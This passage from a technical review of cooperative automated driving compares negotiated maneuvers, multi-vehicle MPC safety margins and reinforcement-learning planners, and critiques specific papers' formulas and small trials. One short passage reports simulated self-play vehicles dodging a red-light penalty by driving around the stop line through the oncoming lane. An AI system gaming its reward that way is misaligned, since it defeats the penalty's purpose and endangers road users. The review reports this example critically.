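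Even when the follower explicitly agrees, its commitment has to be conditional, because it must still brake or swerve if a hazard appears. The follower keeps the gap open unless safety requires otherwise, and reports at once if it cannot. The ego vehicle should be able to stay in its own lane until it has started to cross the line. If a refusal or an outside vehicle stops the maneuver, ordinary traffic rules apply again.

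ETSI suggests that messages should indicate whether a human or software is driving, since human drivers may not follow the plan their car broadcasts.

Vehicles without compatible radios limit what agreements can achieve, especially when a maneuver needs two partners. In one of ETSI's examples, a car has to leave a blocked lane, so one vehicle opens a gap and another must stay out of it. If 20% of vehicles have the radio and are spread randomly through traffic, both partners have it only 4% of the time.

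### Ties and deadlocks

Traffic rules settle most conflicts by giving one vehicle priority. When two vehicles have an equal right to a gap, ETSI gives priority to the one that broadcasts its intent and trajectory first. But they may transmit within milliseconds of each other, and each may register its own broadcast as the first.

The state machine could have failed in the Austin standoff if the Waymo and the Cybercab had both used it and each had asked the other to back up. Each would have counted as busy with its own request, so neither would have accepted the other's. Both would have given up after one second and could then have asked again, prolonging the standoff. ETSI's fallback of slowing down prevents collisions, but it would not have cleared a street where everyone had already stopped.

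The requests already contain enough information to break such a tie. Each includes the time its sender started asking, so the vehicle that asked later could give way. If the times were equal, the vehicles could use their identification numbers to decide. This works only if every manufacturer adopts the same rule, the vehicles' clocks are synchronized, and the vehicles report their times honestly.

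Agreement is harder to reach when one vehicle's consent depends on another's. In ETSI's overtaking example, a vehicle can make room by moving into the third lane, but it may first need the agreement of a vehicle already there. The state machine pairs each requesting vehicle with one partner and has no step for this second negotiation. Allowing chains of requests could leave vehicles waiting in a circle, with A waiting for B, B for C and C for A. A time limit ends the waiting, but the same circle can form again unless the vehicles share an order of priority.

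### Reasons to refuse, exaggerate or keep quiet

Cooperation puts the vehicle that gives way at a disadvantage. In the earlier merge, the follower lost 0.8 seconds by making room and gained nothing. A manufacturer could make its own customers' trips slightly faster by programming cars to ask for room often and rarely grant it, but if every manufacturer did this, requests would be useless.

ETSI proposes that vehicles attach a "cooperation cost" to each trajectory. A value of −1 is the best trajectory the vehicle could drive if all others got out of its way, and 1 is the greatest inconvenience it would accept to help. There is no standard formula, but a simple version would be

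c = 2 (J − J_best) / (J_max − J_best) − 1

where J is the vehicle's internal cost for the trajectory. Suppose J is 20 and J_best is 10. A car that accepts costs up to 30 reports 0, while a more patient car that accepts up to 50 reports −0.5 for exactly the same delay. Others will then tend to ask the patient car for help. Its manufacturer can avoid this by lowering J_max, and no outsider can check whether the new figure is sincere.

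ETSI acknowledges that manufacturers will report different costs for the same trajectory, and treats these costs only as a rough guide. Priority should depend on traffic rules rather than on these costs, because other vehicles can observe who is in which lane. The first-sender rule can also be abused, because it rewards vehicles for claiming a gap before they need it. The state machine limits this by requiring the maneuver's expected finish to fall within the five-second trajectory.

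Companies may also hesitate to broadcast their vehicles' plans, because a competitor that collected a robotaxi's planned trajectories could study which gaps it accepts and how it revises its decisions. It is unclear how much this worries companies in practice. Competitors can already film the car's movements, although the film would not show plans that the car abandoned. An acceptance or refusal reveals less than a full trajectory, but is also less useful to other vehicles.

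European industry guidance suggests some willingness to share plans. *Features* (2025), by the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, an association of vehicle manufacturers, suppliers and research organizations, recommends but does not require that vehicles broadcast their predicted path if they have one. Its list of features does not include negotiating maneuvers. It also requires vehicles to change the certificates attached to their messages, which makes it harder to follow one vehicle over time. Sharing a planned trajectory is also optional in the standards, but Molina-Masegosa and colleagues argue that this should be reconsidered in light of their results.

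### Agreements compared with roadside orders

A neutral third party could avoid some of these problems. Correa, Gozalvez and colleagues proposed adding roadside equipment to a European design that then covered only vehicles, in *Infrastructure Support for Cooperative Maneuvers*. ETSI's study now covers roadside equipment too. A roadside unit has no passengers to favor, may have a better view than any one car, and can prevent ties by putting all approaching vehicles in a single order.

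In the agreement-seeking form, the unit only makes suggestions, such as which toll gate each vehicle should use. All the vehicles concerned must accept before the maneuver starts, and if one refuses, the unit may suggest something else. Agreement is harder to reach in large groups. If ten vehicles each accept with an independent probability of 95%, all ten accept about 60% of the time.

Orders carry more authority, and ETSI reserves them for senders with special authorization, such as police, rescue services and road maintenance crews. The sender explains why it is giving the order, but the joint maneuver still starts only once every vehicle it needs has accepted. Each receiving vehicle also checks the message before passing it to its driving software, so the sender can't control the vehicle directly. ETSI leaves open what responsibility manufacturers would have for vehicles that receive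 orders, and what extra protection against cyberattacks those vehicles would need.

Roadside coordination works only where someone has installed and maintained the equipment, and one faulty unit can mislead every vehicle nearby. Some manufacturers still see it as a way to bring automated driving into use. In October, Chiang (2026) reported in *Japan's automakers turn to vehicle-road coordination to advance autonomous driving* that Nissan, Subaru and Toyota were demonstrating systems that combine onboard technology with cloud data, sensors and communications. A busy merge or toll plaza might justify the expense, but a narrow residential street probably would not, so vehicles that meet there would still have to agree on a maneuver between themselves or through their operators.

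## Planning by optimization with safety margins

Joint planning extends model predictive control (MPC) from one vehicle to several. It computes the trajectories of a whole group by solving one optimization problem, whereas a negotiated lane change settles one conflict between two vehicles. It is hard to choose safety margins that are large enough to keep the vehicles apart when their positions are uncertain, but not so large that no plan exists.

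### The joint problem

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Uncertainty Aware Autonomous Cooperative Planning*, set out a typical version for a platoon that changes lanes. Their planner, MUACP, covers perception, motion and communication uncertainty in a single formulation. Each vehicle has a state z, made up of its position along the road x, its position across the road y, its heading φ and its speed v. For each time step the planner chooses two controls u, the acceleration a and the steering angle δ. A motion model gives the state one step later:

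x_next = x + v cos(φ + β) Δt

y_next = y + v sin(φ + β) Δt

φ_next = φ + v cos β tan δ Δt / L

v_next = v + a Δt

L is the distance between the axles, and β is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction its center moves. Each step Δt lasts 0.05 seconds, so a car at 15 meters per second covers 0.75 meters per step. The planner simplifies the model for small angles, so cos β tan δ should become δ. The paper has βδ instead, which is probably a misprint because it would make a car with a steering angle of 0.1 radians turn about 20 times too slowly.

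The cost to be minimized is a sum over all vehicles and steps:

Σ ( ‖z − z_ref‖ + ‖u‖ + ‖Δu‖ )

The first term measures deviation from a reference trajectory z_ref, the second the effort of steering and accelerating, and the third abrupt changes in either. Weights set the relative importance of the terms. In MUACP, a deviation across the road has 100 times the weight of one along it. The solution must stay within physical limits, here 4 m/s² of acceleration or braking and 0.3 radians (17 degrees) of steering.

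Finally, no two vehicles may overlap at any step. MUACP models each car as a rectangle because circles would prevent cars from driving side by side in adjacent lanes. A circle around a car 4.5 meters long and 1.8 meters wide is 4.8 meters across, so the circles around two such cars centered in adjacent 3.7-meter lanes would overlap, even though the cars are 1.9 meters apart. For each pair of cars, the solver looks for a straight strip of road, at least d_min wide, that separates the two rectangles. Such a strip exists exactly when the rectangles are at least d_min apart. The strip's direction becomes an extra variable in the problem, which is easier for a solver than comparing every point of one car with every point of the other.

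*U-OBCA* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same strip method for a car parking in a tight space. In the paper's simulation, three other planners approximated the vehicles with ellipses, and none of them found a path into the space.

### One solver, a priority order or shared work

A central solver receives every vehicle's state and computes all the trajectories together. This can produce the best joint plan, but the number of pairs to keep apart rises quickly, from 6 with four vehicles to 190 with twenty. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Real-Time Coordination of CAVs*, compared a central solver with a distributed version of the same planner at a simulated junction without signals:

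| Vehicles | Pairs | Central solver | Distributed solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 231 ms | 47 ms |
| 8 | 28 | 872 ms | 64 ms |
| 12 | 66 | 1,649 ms | 73 ms |
| 16 | 120 | 3,768 ms | 80 ms |
| 20 | 190 | 6,574 ms | 86 ms |

The planner was meant to replan every 100 milliseconds, so the central solver was too slow even for four vehicles. Its solve time grew roughly in proportion to the number of vehicle pairs. The distributed solver's times rose slowly, partly because each vehicle accounted for at most five others. These times exclude the time needed to send messages.

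Central solving is not always this slow. In *Distributed Optimization for Traffic Light Control and Connected Automated Vehicle Coordination* (2024), a central solver took 13 milliseconds for ten agents and 167 for thirty, while the distributed method took 12 and 53. By contrast, *Optimizing Highway Traffic Flow in Mixed Autonomy* (2025) considers planners that choose from a fixed set of actions, where the central search grows exponentially. With three possible actions, five steps and four vehicles, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, joint plans. If each vehicle searches only its own actions, one round covers 4 × 3⁵ = 972 plans.

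Communication is simple with a central server. According to *Coordinated Car-following Using Distributed MPC* (2025), vehicles only need to send their starting conditions and receive their solutions, about ten times a second, because any bargaining happens inside the server. But if the server fails, every vehicle stops receiving new plans. *Simultaneous Computation with Multiple Prioritizations in Multi-Agent Motion Planning* (2025) also points out that most roads have no such server.

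Vehicles can instead plan one at a time in priority order, as in Mao and colleagues' lane-change framework, with each avoiding the plans of those ranked above it. Each planning problem is small, but vehicles must wait for those ranked above them, so if each takes 20 milliseconds to plan, ten take 200 milliseconds. *Limiting Computation Levels in Prioritized Trajectory Planning with Safety Guarantees* (2024) describes a way to limit this wait by having some vehicles plan at the same time as those ranked above them and avoid every place those vehicles could reach. This saves time but can make the plans overcautious. The last vehicle in the order may also have no room left.

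If a vehicle in the middle of the priority order stops sending plans, the vehicles above it can keep their own plans, provided that it still gets out of their way. The vehicles below it have to predict its movements from their sensor data.

In distributed solving, all the vehicles plan at once and then adjust. Bai and colleagues use a method called ADMM, which breaks the joint problem into one problem per vehicle and adds a penalty for conflicts between plans. After each round, the vehicles exchange trajectories, raise the penalty where conflicts remain and solve again. Each vehicle shifts its plan only halfway toward its new best one, because two new plans might conflict even if each is safe with the other vehicle's old plan. If vehicles A and B both shift halfway, the result is the average of two safe pairs: A's new plan with B's old one, and A's old plan with B's new one.

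The average of two safe pairs is guaranteed to be safe only if the constraints are convex, meaning any mixture of two allowed solutions is also allowed. Collision avoidance isn't convex, because the average of passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right is driving into it. Bai and colleagues therefore approximate each forbidden area with a straight boundary, based on where the vehicles expect to be. The vehicles can then stop negotiating after any round and still have a usable plan, though a later round might have improved it.

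Bai and colleagues tested the method on four small robots at a laboratory junction. When a moving obstacle without a radio crossed their path, replanning took up to 105 milliseconds, slightly over the time limit. Whenever replanning ran late, the robots continued with the previous plan. They succeeded in 48 of 50 trials with the obstacle and 49 of 50 without it. The robots drove at no more than 0.6 meters per second, so an old plan remained useful for longer than it would on a highway.

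A distributed planner can still depend on one participant. In MUACP, each vehicle solves its own part of the problem, but the leader broadcasts the reference paths and vehicle states that the followers use. If the leader's radio fails, the followers have no new reference. *Network-Realised Model Predictive Control Part II* (2025) argues that platoon designs in which the leader has to reach every follower place an impractical burden on the radio network.

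### How MUACP turns confidence into distance

Zhang and colleagues start from a chance constraint, which limits the probability of a bad event. The probability that vehicle k overlaps vehicle j, given the error c in j's detected state, must not exceed a limit ε:

P(k overlaps j + c) ≤ ε

To calculate this probability, the planner would need the distribution of c, which is unknown. The paper therefore replaces the constraint with a minimum distance that depends on the detector's confidence score ρ:

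d = d_min + (1 − ρ) × d_max

Here d_max is meant to be the detector's largest error. With d_max = 2 meters, the margin adds 0.6 meters to d_min at a confidence of 0.7 and nothing at full confidence.

Communication affects the margin through ρ. As in Bhatt and colleagues' system, the ego vehicle keeps the most confident report of each object, whether its own or another vehicle's. Suppose another vehicle has a better view and reports the object with confidence 0.95. If the message arrives, the extra margin falls from 0.6 to 0.1 meters. If only 10% of messages arrive, the extra margin averages 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.55 meters, but at any given step it is either 0.1 or 0.6 meters, and it can switch from one step to the next. A plan that was acceptable with the smaller margin can therefore violate the larger one 0.05 seconds later, before the car has had time to move over.

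The rule for slippery roads is different again. It adds a penalty to the cost,

α ‖Δz‖²

where Δz is the mismatch between the planned and estimated states, and α rises with the rate of rainfall. A penalty discourages plans with large mismatches but does not reserve any space for them. In the tests α was 0.1, so a mismatch of half a meter would cost 0.025. With the paper's weights, straying half a meter sideways from the reference path would cost at least 200 times as much. The formulation also keeps the same braking limit in the rain. From 15 meters per second, a car needs 28 meters to stop at 4 m/s², but 56 meters if the wet road allows only 2.

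### Why the margin does not enforce the limit

The limit ε does not appear in the formula for the margin, so tightening it from 10% to 0.1% would not change how the vehicles drive.

Suppose that errors in another car's position are uniform within 1 meter either way along one axis. The error exceeds the extra margin when the car is more than 0.6 meters closer to the ego vehicle than it appears, which happens in (1 − 0.6)/2 = 20% of cases. A d_min of at least 0.4 meters would cover the remaining error, but safety would then depend on a constant not derived from ε.

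Zhang and colleagues' tests also include errors in heading and speed, not just position. The heading errors reach 0.5, presumably in radians. Turning a car of the dimensions they use by that much about its center moves its outermost corner nearly a meter sideways. Speed errors of up to 1 meter per second can add another meter after one second, but the margin does not grow with time.

The rule works only if larger errors get lower confidence scores, which even a calibrated score may not ensure, as described earlier. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests in CARLA, a driving simulator, the leader was partly hidden, so the detector put its box in the wrong place but also gave it a low score. MUACP kept a larger distance and completed the lane change, while a version that ignored uncertainty collided. The method worked as intended here, but this is a single example.

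### What the 20 runs compared

For their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran 20 random simulations per setting. A run was successful if every vehicle reached the target lane without a collision.

| Planner | Success, three vehicles | Success, six vehicles | Time for the maneuver |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUACP | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.25 s |
| Cooperative MPC without uncertainty | 0.90 | 0.65 | 1.95 s |
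| MPC for a single vehicle | 0.85 | 0.55 | 1.90 s |

With six vehicles, that is 19 successes compared with 13 and 11. These samples are small, and a later section considers their statistical weight. The comparison also leaves out most of what distinguishes MUACP. Motion uncertainty was turned off, so the penalty for slippery roads did not apply. Only 10% of messages arrived, but every detection had a confidence of 0.7. The highest confidence was therefore 0.7 whether or not a message arrived, and the extra margin was always 0.6 meters.

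The results are good evidence that some margin is better than none when positions are off by up to a meter. They do not show that a margin based on confidence works better than a constant 0.6 meters, because no planner in the comparison used that constant margin. It is also hard to tell why the maneuver was faster. Zhang and colleagues attribute the speed to cooperation, but one of the slower planners was cooperative too, and a wider margin would not normally speed up a lane change.

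The paper also compares trajectories in heavy rain with and without the penalty. The trajectories with the penalty are smoother, but those without it come from the older cooperative planner, which differs in other ways too.

### Margins derived from a probability

Other methods derive the margin from the error distribution or from limits on the error. The table applies them to the same uniform error of up to 1 meter, with a limit of 5% where the method uses one:

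| Method | Extra margin | Errors toward the ego vehicle that exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| MUACP, confidence 0.7 | 0.60 m | 20% |
| MUACP, after a report at 0.95 with the same errors | 0.10 m | 45% |
| Chance constraint, true distribution known | 0.90 m | 5% |
| Chance constraint, normal distribution assumed | 0.95 m | 2.5% |
| Worst case | 1.00 m | 0% |
| Distributionally robust, 2 cm average mismatch | 1.35 m | 0% |

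Bai and colleagues use a true chance constraint within a cooperative planner. They assume normally distributed errors, with standard deviations σ_i and σ_j along the line between two vehicles. The distance between the vehicles must then exceed the basic safety distance by at least

Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) × √(σ_i² + σ_j²)

where Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) is the number of standard deviations that a normal error exceeds with probability ε. This is 1.64 for a limit of 5% and 2.33 for 1%. If each vehicle's standard deviation is 0.3 meters, the margin is 0.70 meters at 5% and 0.99 at 1%. If the standard deviations double by the end of the plan, so does the margin.

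Their planner is also designed to keep uncertainty from growing. It chooses each trajectory together with how strongly the vehicle will correct deviations from it, and it limits how much uncertainty may remain at the end. In a simulation with 20 vehicles, planning with uncertainty reduced the collision rate from 8.0% to 4.5%, which is still far too high for real traffic. It also shortened the time to clear the junction from 16.9 to 14.4 seconds, because the vehicles could pass closer together where their positions were well known. Computation time rose from 35 to 86 milliseconds.

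Part of the reason may be the limit, which Bai and colleagues set at 10% for each pair of vehicles at each step. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a textbook, warns that limiting the risk at each step does not automatically guarantee the same limit over the whole plan. A plan with 20 steps and five neighbors has 100 separate limits. If the risk were split equally, each limit would have to be 0.01% to guarantee a total risk below 1% regardless of how the errors are related. With the standard deviations above, the margin would then be 1.6 meters, most of the 1.9 meters between two cars in adjacent lanes.

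Splitting the risk in this way is very cautious, because errors in successive steps are usually related and most steps are not close calls. Wang and colleagues measured the difference in their parking simulation. They planned trajectories with 100 steps and tested each one 1,000 times with random errors:

| Limit per obstacle and step | Trials without a collision | Cost of the trajectory |
|---|---|---|
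| 1% | 97.1% | 37.2 |
| 10% | 87.0% | 10.5 |
| Uncertainty ignored | 1.4% | 10.3 |

If every step had carried an independent 1% risk, 63% of trials would have ended in a collision. In fact, 2.9% did, nearly three times the 1% limit for a single step. The limit also changed the maneuver. With a 1% limit, the car waited for a moving obstacle to pass before parking, while with a 10% limit it went first, much as it did when the planner ignored uncertainty.

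A chance constraint depends on accurate uncertainty estimates. Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) explain in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* that when the estimates are overconfident, the robot's calculated risk stays within the limit but it still collides too often. Underconfident estimates may make the robot stop because no route seems safe enough.

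Extreme underconfidence can have the opposite effect, called probability dilution. Suppose a robot must stop when the collision probability exceeds 5%. If a person is equally likely to be anywhere along a 4-meter line, and the robot's path covers 2 meters of it, the probability is 50% and the robot stops. If the tracker is so poor that the person could be anywhere along 100 meters, the probability falls to 2% and the robot may drive through, although its estimate of the person's position is worse. The formula used by Bai and colleagues avoids this problem because its margin always grows with the standard deviation.

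Other drivers may also do several different things. Li, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Hierarchical Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, combine predictions of several maneuvers with joint chance constraints, which limit the probability that any of a group of requirements fails. Under their assumptions, they also prove recursive feasibility, which means that a planner with a valid plan now will also have one at the next step. This is useful when safety margins change from step to step.

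### Planning for the worst case

Robust MPC uses a hard bound on the error instead of a probability. As *Dynamic Constraint Tightening for Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Racing via Contraction Analysis* (2026) explains, the planner surrounds its trajectory with a tube that contains every path the vehicle could take. It then subtracts the size of the tube from the available space and plans a single trajectory in what is left.

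Feedback keeps the tube from growing without limit. Suppose disturbances can push a car off its path by up to 0.1 meters per step, and the controller removes 20% of any deviation at each step. Then the deviation can never exceed 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 meters. Without corrections, it could reach 2 meters after 20 steps. Two such cars need at least 1 meter between their planned positions, in addition to their own size, because each could drift 0.5 meters toward the other.

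Giving each car its own tube is not enough, because a collision constraint depends on the tubes of both vehicles. *Robust Multi-Agent Safety via Tube-Based Tightened Exponential Barrier Functions* (2025) makes this point about collision constraints in general. A cooperative planner can account for this dependence by planning nearby vehicles together. In *Online Adaptive Clustering in Robust Distributed Model Predictive Control* (2026), vehicles form groups that change over time, and each group treats the influence of the others as a bounded disturbance. Smaller groups make each optimization problem smaller, but the tube must then cover more of the other vehicles' behavior.

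The safety guarantee holds only if the uncertainty stays within the assumed bound, but a bound wide enough to cover every case may leave no feasible plan. *Safe Adaptive-Sampling Control via Robust M-Step Hold Model Predictive Control* (2026) gives an example in which the first vehicle of a platoon must keep its distance from the car ahead between a minimum and a maximum. If the model puts no limit on the speed the car ahead can reach, no controller can guarantee keeping up, so the set of safe states is empty. Assuming that the car ahead obeys a speed limit makes the problem solvable, but the guarantee no longer holds if the car exceeds that limit.

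Researchers have made tubes less conservative. In simulations with robot arms, *Robust Convex Model Predictive Control with collision avoidance guarantees for robot manipulators* (2025) found that a tube that changes size along the plan could handle more than three times as much uncertainty as one of fixed size. In every run, ordinary MPC reached a point where no valid plan existed. *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC* (2025) estimates the range of disturbances from data instead of assuming the worst conceivable range. This leaves more room to plan, but the guarantee becomes probabilistic because the data may not include the largest disturbance.

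### Allowing for a wrong distribution

Distributionally robust MPC lies between these approaches. The planner starts with an estimated error distribution but guards against every distribution within a certain distance of it. The usual measure is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

*DR2-MPPI* (Beklaryan, Barseghyan and colleagues, 2026) turns this directly into extra space. It measures risk by the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. In the example with errors of up to 1 meter, the worst 5% lie between 0.9 and 1 meter, so their average is 0.95 meters. If the true distribution may differ from the estimate by an average of 2 centimeters, the whole mismatch could, in the worst case, fall on the worst 5% of outcomes and raise their average by 0.02/0.05 = 0.4 meters. The margin is then 0.95 + 0.4 =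 1.35 meters. It exceeds the worst-case margin of 1 meter because this method does not assume that errors stop there.

The distance between the distributions is itself an assumption. Beklaryan and colleagues prove that their margin is sufficient if the true distribution is within the chosen distance, but in their experiments they chose that distance by trial and do not claim that it gives statistical coverage. An engineer could estimate it from prediction errors on new data, but conditions on the road may differ from those in the data. Wang and colleagues, who also use a Wasserstein distance, criticize fixed safety distances as heuristic and slow to tune, but their own radius of 0.001 also needs justification.

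The same idea can apply to slippery roads. *DRCC-LPVMPC* (Fang, Li et al., 2026) treats the difference between a simple vehicle model and the car's actual motion as an error with an unknown distribution. It builds constraints from a finite set of samples and solves the resulting problem in real time. Unlike MUACP's penalty, these constraints add space when the car follows its commands less accurately, as long as the samples include such conditions.

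The added computation is manageable for one vehicle. Wang and colleagues' planner took 0.11 seconds per plan on average, compared with 0.07 to 0.09 for four planners that used ellipses. In 100 random corridors, it steered a simulated wheelchair to its goal 97% of the time, compared with 82 to 84% for those four planners and 35% for the same planner when it ignored uncertainty. These tests involved no negotiation between vehicles, so they do not show how the method would perform in a large platoon.

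In simulation, Beklaryan and colleagues' planner had no collisions in 100 runs controlling a ground vehicle and one collision in 100 runs controlling a small drone. Its average planning times were similar to those of two planners that do not account for errors in the assumed distribution. In tests with a real drone, it was the only planner configuration without a collision, but each configuration flew only five times.

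## Planning with learned policies

An MPC planner solves a new optimization problem at every step, and the solution can arrive too late to use. A learned policy moves most of this computation to training. The policy, usually a neural network, maps a vehicle's observations directly to an action, such as an acceleration and a steering angle. A small network can respond within milliseconds, but it has no explicit constraints that an engineer could check.

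### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a policy drives in a simulator and receives a reward after each action, such as a small positive number for progress or a large negative one for a collision. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and steps of 0.05 seconds, a collision five seconds ahead counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

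When several vehicles learn together, each acts on its own partial view of the scene. This is harder than training one vehicle because, as *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) points out, each agent's learning changes the environment for all the others. If following vehicles learn to yield more often, an ego policy that has learned to wait for them will wait unnecessarily. A common remedy is centralized training, in which the software that scores each situation receives information about the whole scene, while each policy receives only what its vehicle would observe on the road.

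Memory helps with the partial view. If a truck hides the follower for a second, a policy without memory acts as if the follower had vanished. A recurrent network carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. In a gated recurrent unit, or GRU, each number changes according to

h_new = (1 − z) h_old + z c

where c comes mainly from the latest observation and z is a gate between 0 and 1 that the network also calculates. With z at 0.1, about 35% of the old value remains after ten steps. Training can teach the network to keep z low for information it will need later, such as the speed of a car that has just gone out of sight.

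### DRLACP step by step

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Cooperative Learning Based Planning Strategy*, trained a policy for a platoon that changes lanes. Their planner, DRLACP, sets its safety distance from confidence scores, as MUACP does, but replaces the solver with a method called soft actor-critic. An actor network chooses actions, and two critic networks estimate how much future reward those actions will bring. All three contain GRUs. Training repeats four steps:

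1. The actor takes in the current vehicle state, updates its memory, and outputs an average and a spread for acceleration and steering. It draws an action at random from that range, within the vehicle's limits.
2. The simulator carries out the action for 0.05 seconds and returns a reward R. The software stores the state, action, reward and next state.
3. Both critics, Q₁ and Q₂, adjust their estimates toward R + γ(min(Q₁, Q₂) − α log π), evaluated at the next state. Taking the lower estimate counters a tendency to be too optimistic. The term with π, the probability of the chosen action, favors unpredictable actions, so the actor keeps trying alternatives.
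4. The actor shifts toward actions that the critics rate highly.

The reward starts with the negative of a cost that has the same three terms as MUACP's. It then subtracts a penalty for coming too close to the car in front,

σ₁ max(1 − Δx/(d + l) ∓ Δy/(W/2 + w), 0)

where Δx and Δy are the distances along and across the road, d is the minimum safe distance, l and w are the car's length and width, and W is the width of the lane. The sign before Δy depends on which lane the other car is in. If d is 2 meters, a 4.5-meter car in the same lane needs 6.5 meters between the two centers. At 5.2 meters, the penalty is 0.2σ₁.

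A similar penalty applies to the car behind, but the printed formula uses the car's width of 1.8 meters where the front penalty uses its length of 4.5 meters. This is probably a misprint, because with d at 2 meters, the rear limit would allow two cars' centers to be 3.8 meters apart, and the cars would overlap.

The main test used three vehicles and 20 random trials:

| Planner | Success | Time to change lanes | Computation per step |
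|---|---|---|---|
| DRLACP | 1.00 | 3.05 s | 0.0066 s |
| DRLACP without memory | 0.95 | 2.89 s | 0.0061 s |
| Cooperative MPC | 0.90 | 2.65 s | 0.12 s |
| Single-vehicle MPC | 0.85 | 2.70 s | 0.18 s |

DRLACP's clearest advantage is computation time. It needed 13% of the 0.05-second control step, while the MPC planners needed 2.4 and 3.6 steps per plan. However, it took 0.35 to 0.40 seconds longer to change lanes. Zhang and colleagues cite its higher average speed as a sign of efficiency, but multiplying speed by time gives a lane change of about 45 meters, compared with 36 for cooperative MPC.

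The success counts differ by two or three trials, and this difference cannot be attributed to learning alone. One MPC planner cooperated but ignored uncertainty, and the other did not cooperate. MUACP, which cooperates and accounts for uncertainty, also succeeded in all 20 of its own three-vehicle runs but was not part of this comparison.

The evidence that memory helps is weaker still. The version without it failed one more trial, although it also made larger errors when predicting its own next few actions. As described, training makes little use of the memory, because it draws single steps at random from storage and resets the hidden state each time. The network is therefore never trained to use information from a second earlier, which it would have to do on the road. Storing and replaying whole sequences would fix this.

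### Why a penalty is not a constraint

Breaching a collision limit only lowers DRLACP's reward, so the policy can accept a breach if it gains more on other goals. Suppose σ₁ is 10, so the breach above lowers the reward by 2 points. If merging now avoids losing 3 points elsewhere, breaching the limit gives a higher total reward. With σ₁ at 1,000, the same breach lowers the reward by 200 points, but if it happens in only 1% of merges, the average loss per merge is again 2 points.

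A solver with a hard constraint rejects every trajectory that breaches the limit according to its model, and reports a failure if none remains. DRLACP's formulation begins with a chance constraint, with 0.001% as an example of the maximum probability of a violation, but the reward has no term that measures this probability and the training algorithm has no step that blocks unsafe actions.

A policy can also avoid a penalty while defeating the penalty's purpose. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, penalized simulated vehicles for crossing a stop line at a red light. The line spanned only the lane that entered the junction, so vehicles sometimes drove around it through the oncoming lane. These detours accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they reviewed.

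### A communication term that points the wrong way

DRLACP is also meant to allow for lost messages. It multiplies each confidence score ρ by an outage factor σ_t, takes the highest result, and sets the safety distance to

d_min + (1 − max σ_t ρ) d_max

The paper defines the outage factor as σ_t = σ₀P, where P is the probability that communication fails. A less reliable link therefore raises the fused confidence and shrinks the safety distance. With σ₀ = 1, ρ = 0.9 and d_max = 2 meters, the extra distance is 1.82 meters when 10% of messages fail but only 0.38 meters when 90% fail.

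Replacing P with 1 − P would reverse this, but the formula would still wrongly apply the outage factor to the ego vehicle's own detections, which do not travel by radio. The error may be only in the printed formula, not the software. A success rate from 20 trials would not be enough to tell whether the software has it too, so the simplest check is to raise the outage probability and see whether the vehicles move farther apart.

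### UAMP and the worst plausible driver

DRLACP's uncertainty model covers errors in detection and communication. Cheng and colleagues' method, UAMP, instead deals with human drivers whose intent is unclear. It gives the policy a probability for each action a nearby driver might take and, during training, guards against errors in those probabilities.

UAMP uses the weighted average of the drivers' entropies, described earlier, as a radius ε around the prediction. It considers every distribution Q within this radius and trains the critic V toward the worst of them:

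y = r + γ min_Q E_Q[V]

The distance between two distributions here is the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. Suppose the follower has an 80% chance of staying in its lane and a 20% chance of changing, and the critic assigns these outcomes values of 10 and −40. The probability-weighted average is 0. With a radius of 0.1, up to 10 percentage points can move to the worse outcome, which lowers the value to −5. The entropy of an 80–20 prediction is 0.50, so UAMP would move 50 percentage points, which lowers the value to −25. In practice, UAMP approximates the minimum by sampling, which can miss the worst case.

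The weak point is using entropy as a distance, since a prediction with low entropy can still be wrong. In the earlier example, where the predictor gave lane changes a 1% chance but a third of drivers made them, the predicted and actual distributions are 0.32 apart, but the radius would be only 0.06. A correct 50–50 prediction has no error but gets a radius of 0.69. With five possible actions, entropy can reach 1.61, although no two distributions are more than 1 apart.

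Cheng and colleagues prove a limit on the error in the critic's estimate, but the proof assumes that the truth lies within the radius. Averaging the neighbors' radii can also make the radius too small. If the predictions for three neighbors are each off by 0.3, the prediction for all three together can be off by 0.66, but three radii of 0.3 average to only 0.3. It would be sounder to set the radius by comparing past predictions with what drivers did.

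UAMP still did well in simulation. Travel times below are in simulation steps, and success means finishing without a collision:

| Method | Two lanes | Three lanes | Four lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVCM (fixed rules) | 38.4, 100% | 34.7, 100% | 25.5, 100% |
| IPPO (learned) | 41.2, 100% | 45.4, 96% | 23.5, 100% |
| rMAPPO (learned) | 58.9, 85% | 49.4, 91% | 24.4, 100% |
| P-DRL (learned, with predictions) | 53.3, 94% | 38.2, 98% | 24.2, 98% |
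| MAPPO-PIS (learned, shares intent) | 62.5, 91% | 55.2, 96% | 27.8, 100% |
| UAMP | 38.4, 100% | 31.6, 100% | 21.3, 100% |

According to the text, every method succeeded in all the two-lane runs, but the table shows failures for three of the methods. The table also shows that the fixed rules avoided collisions just as well as UAMP. UAMP gave a smoother ride than the fixed rules and, on the wider roads, a shorter trip.

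The ablations, which remove one part at a time, support the central idea. Adding intent predictions made the vehicles faster, but without worst-case training it also made the ride less comfortable and caused more collisions. Worst-case training removed most of that harm and kept most of the speed. It also made the policy cautious among aggressive drivers, where UAMP took 20.9 steps, compared with 18.2 for rMAPPO and 19.5 for the fixed rules. These results do not test whether varying the radius helps, so a constant radius might have worked as well.

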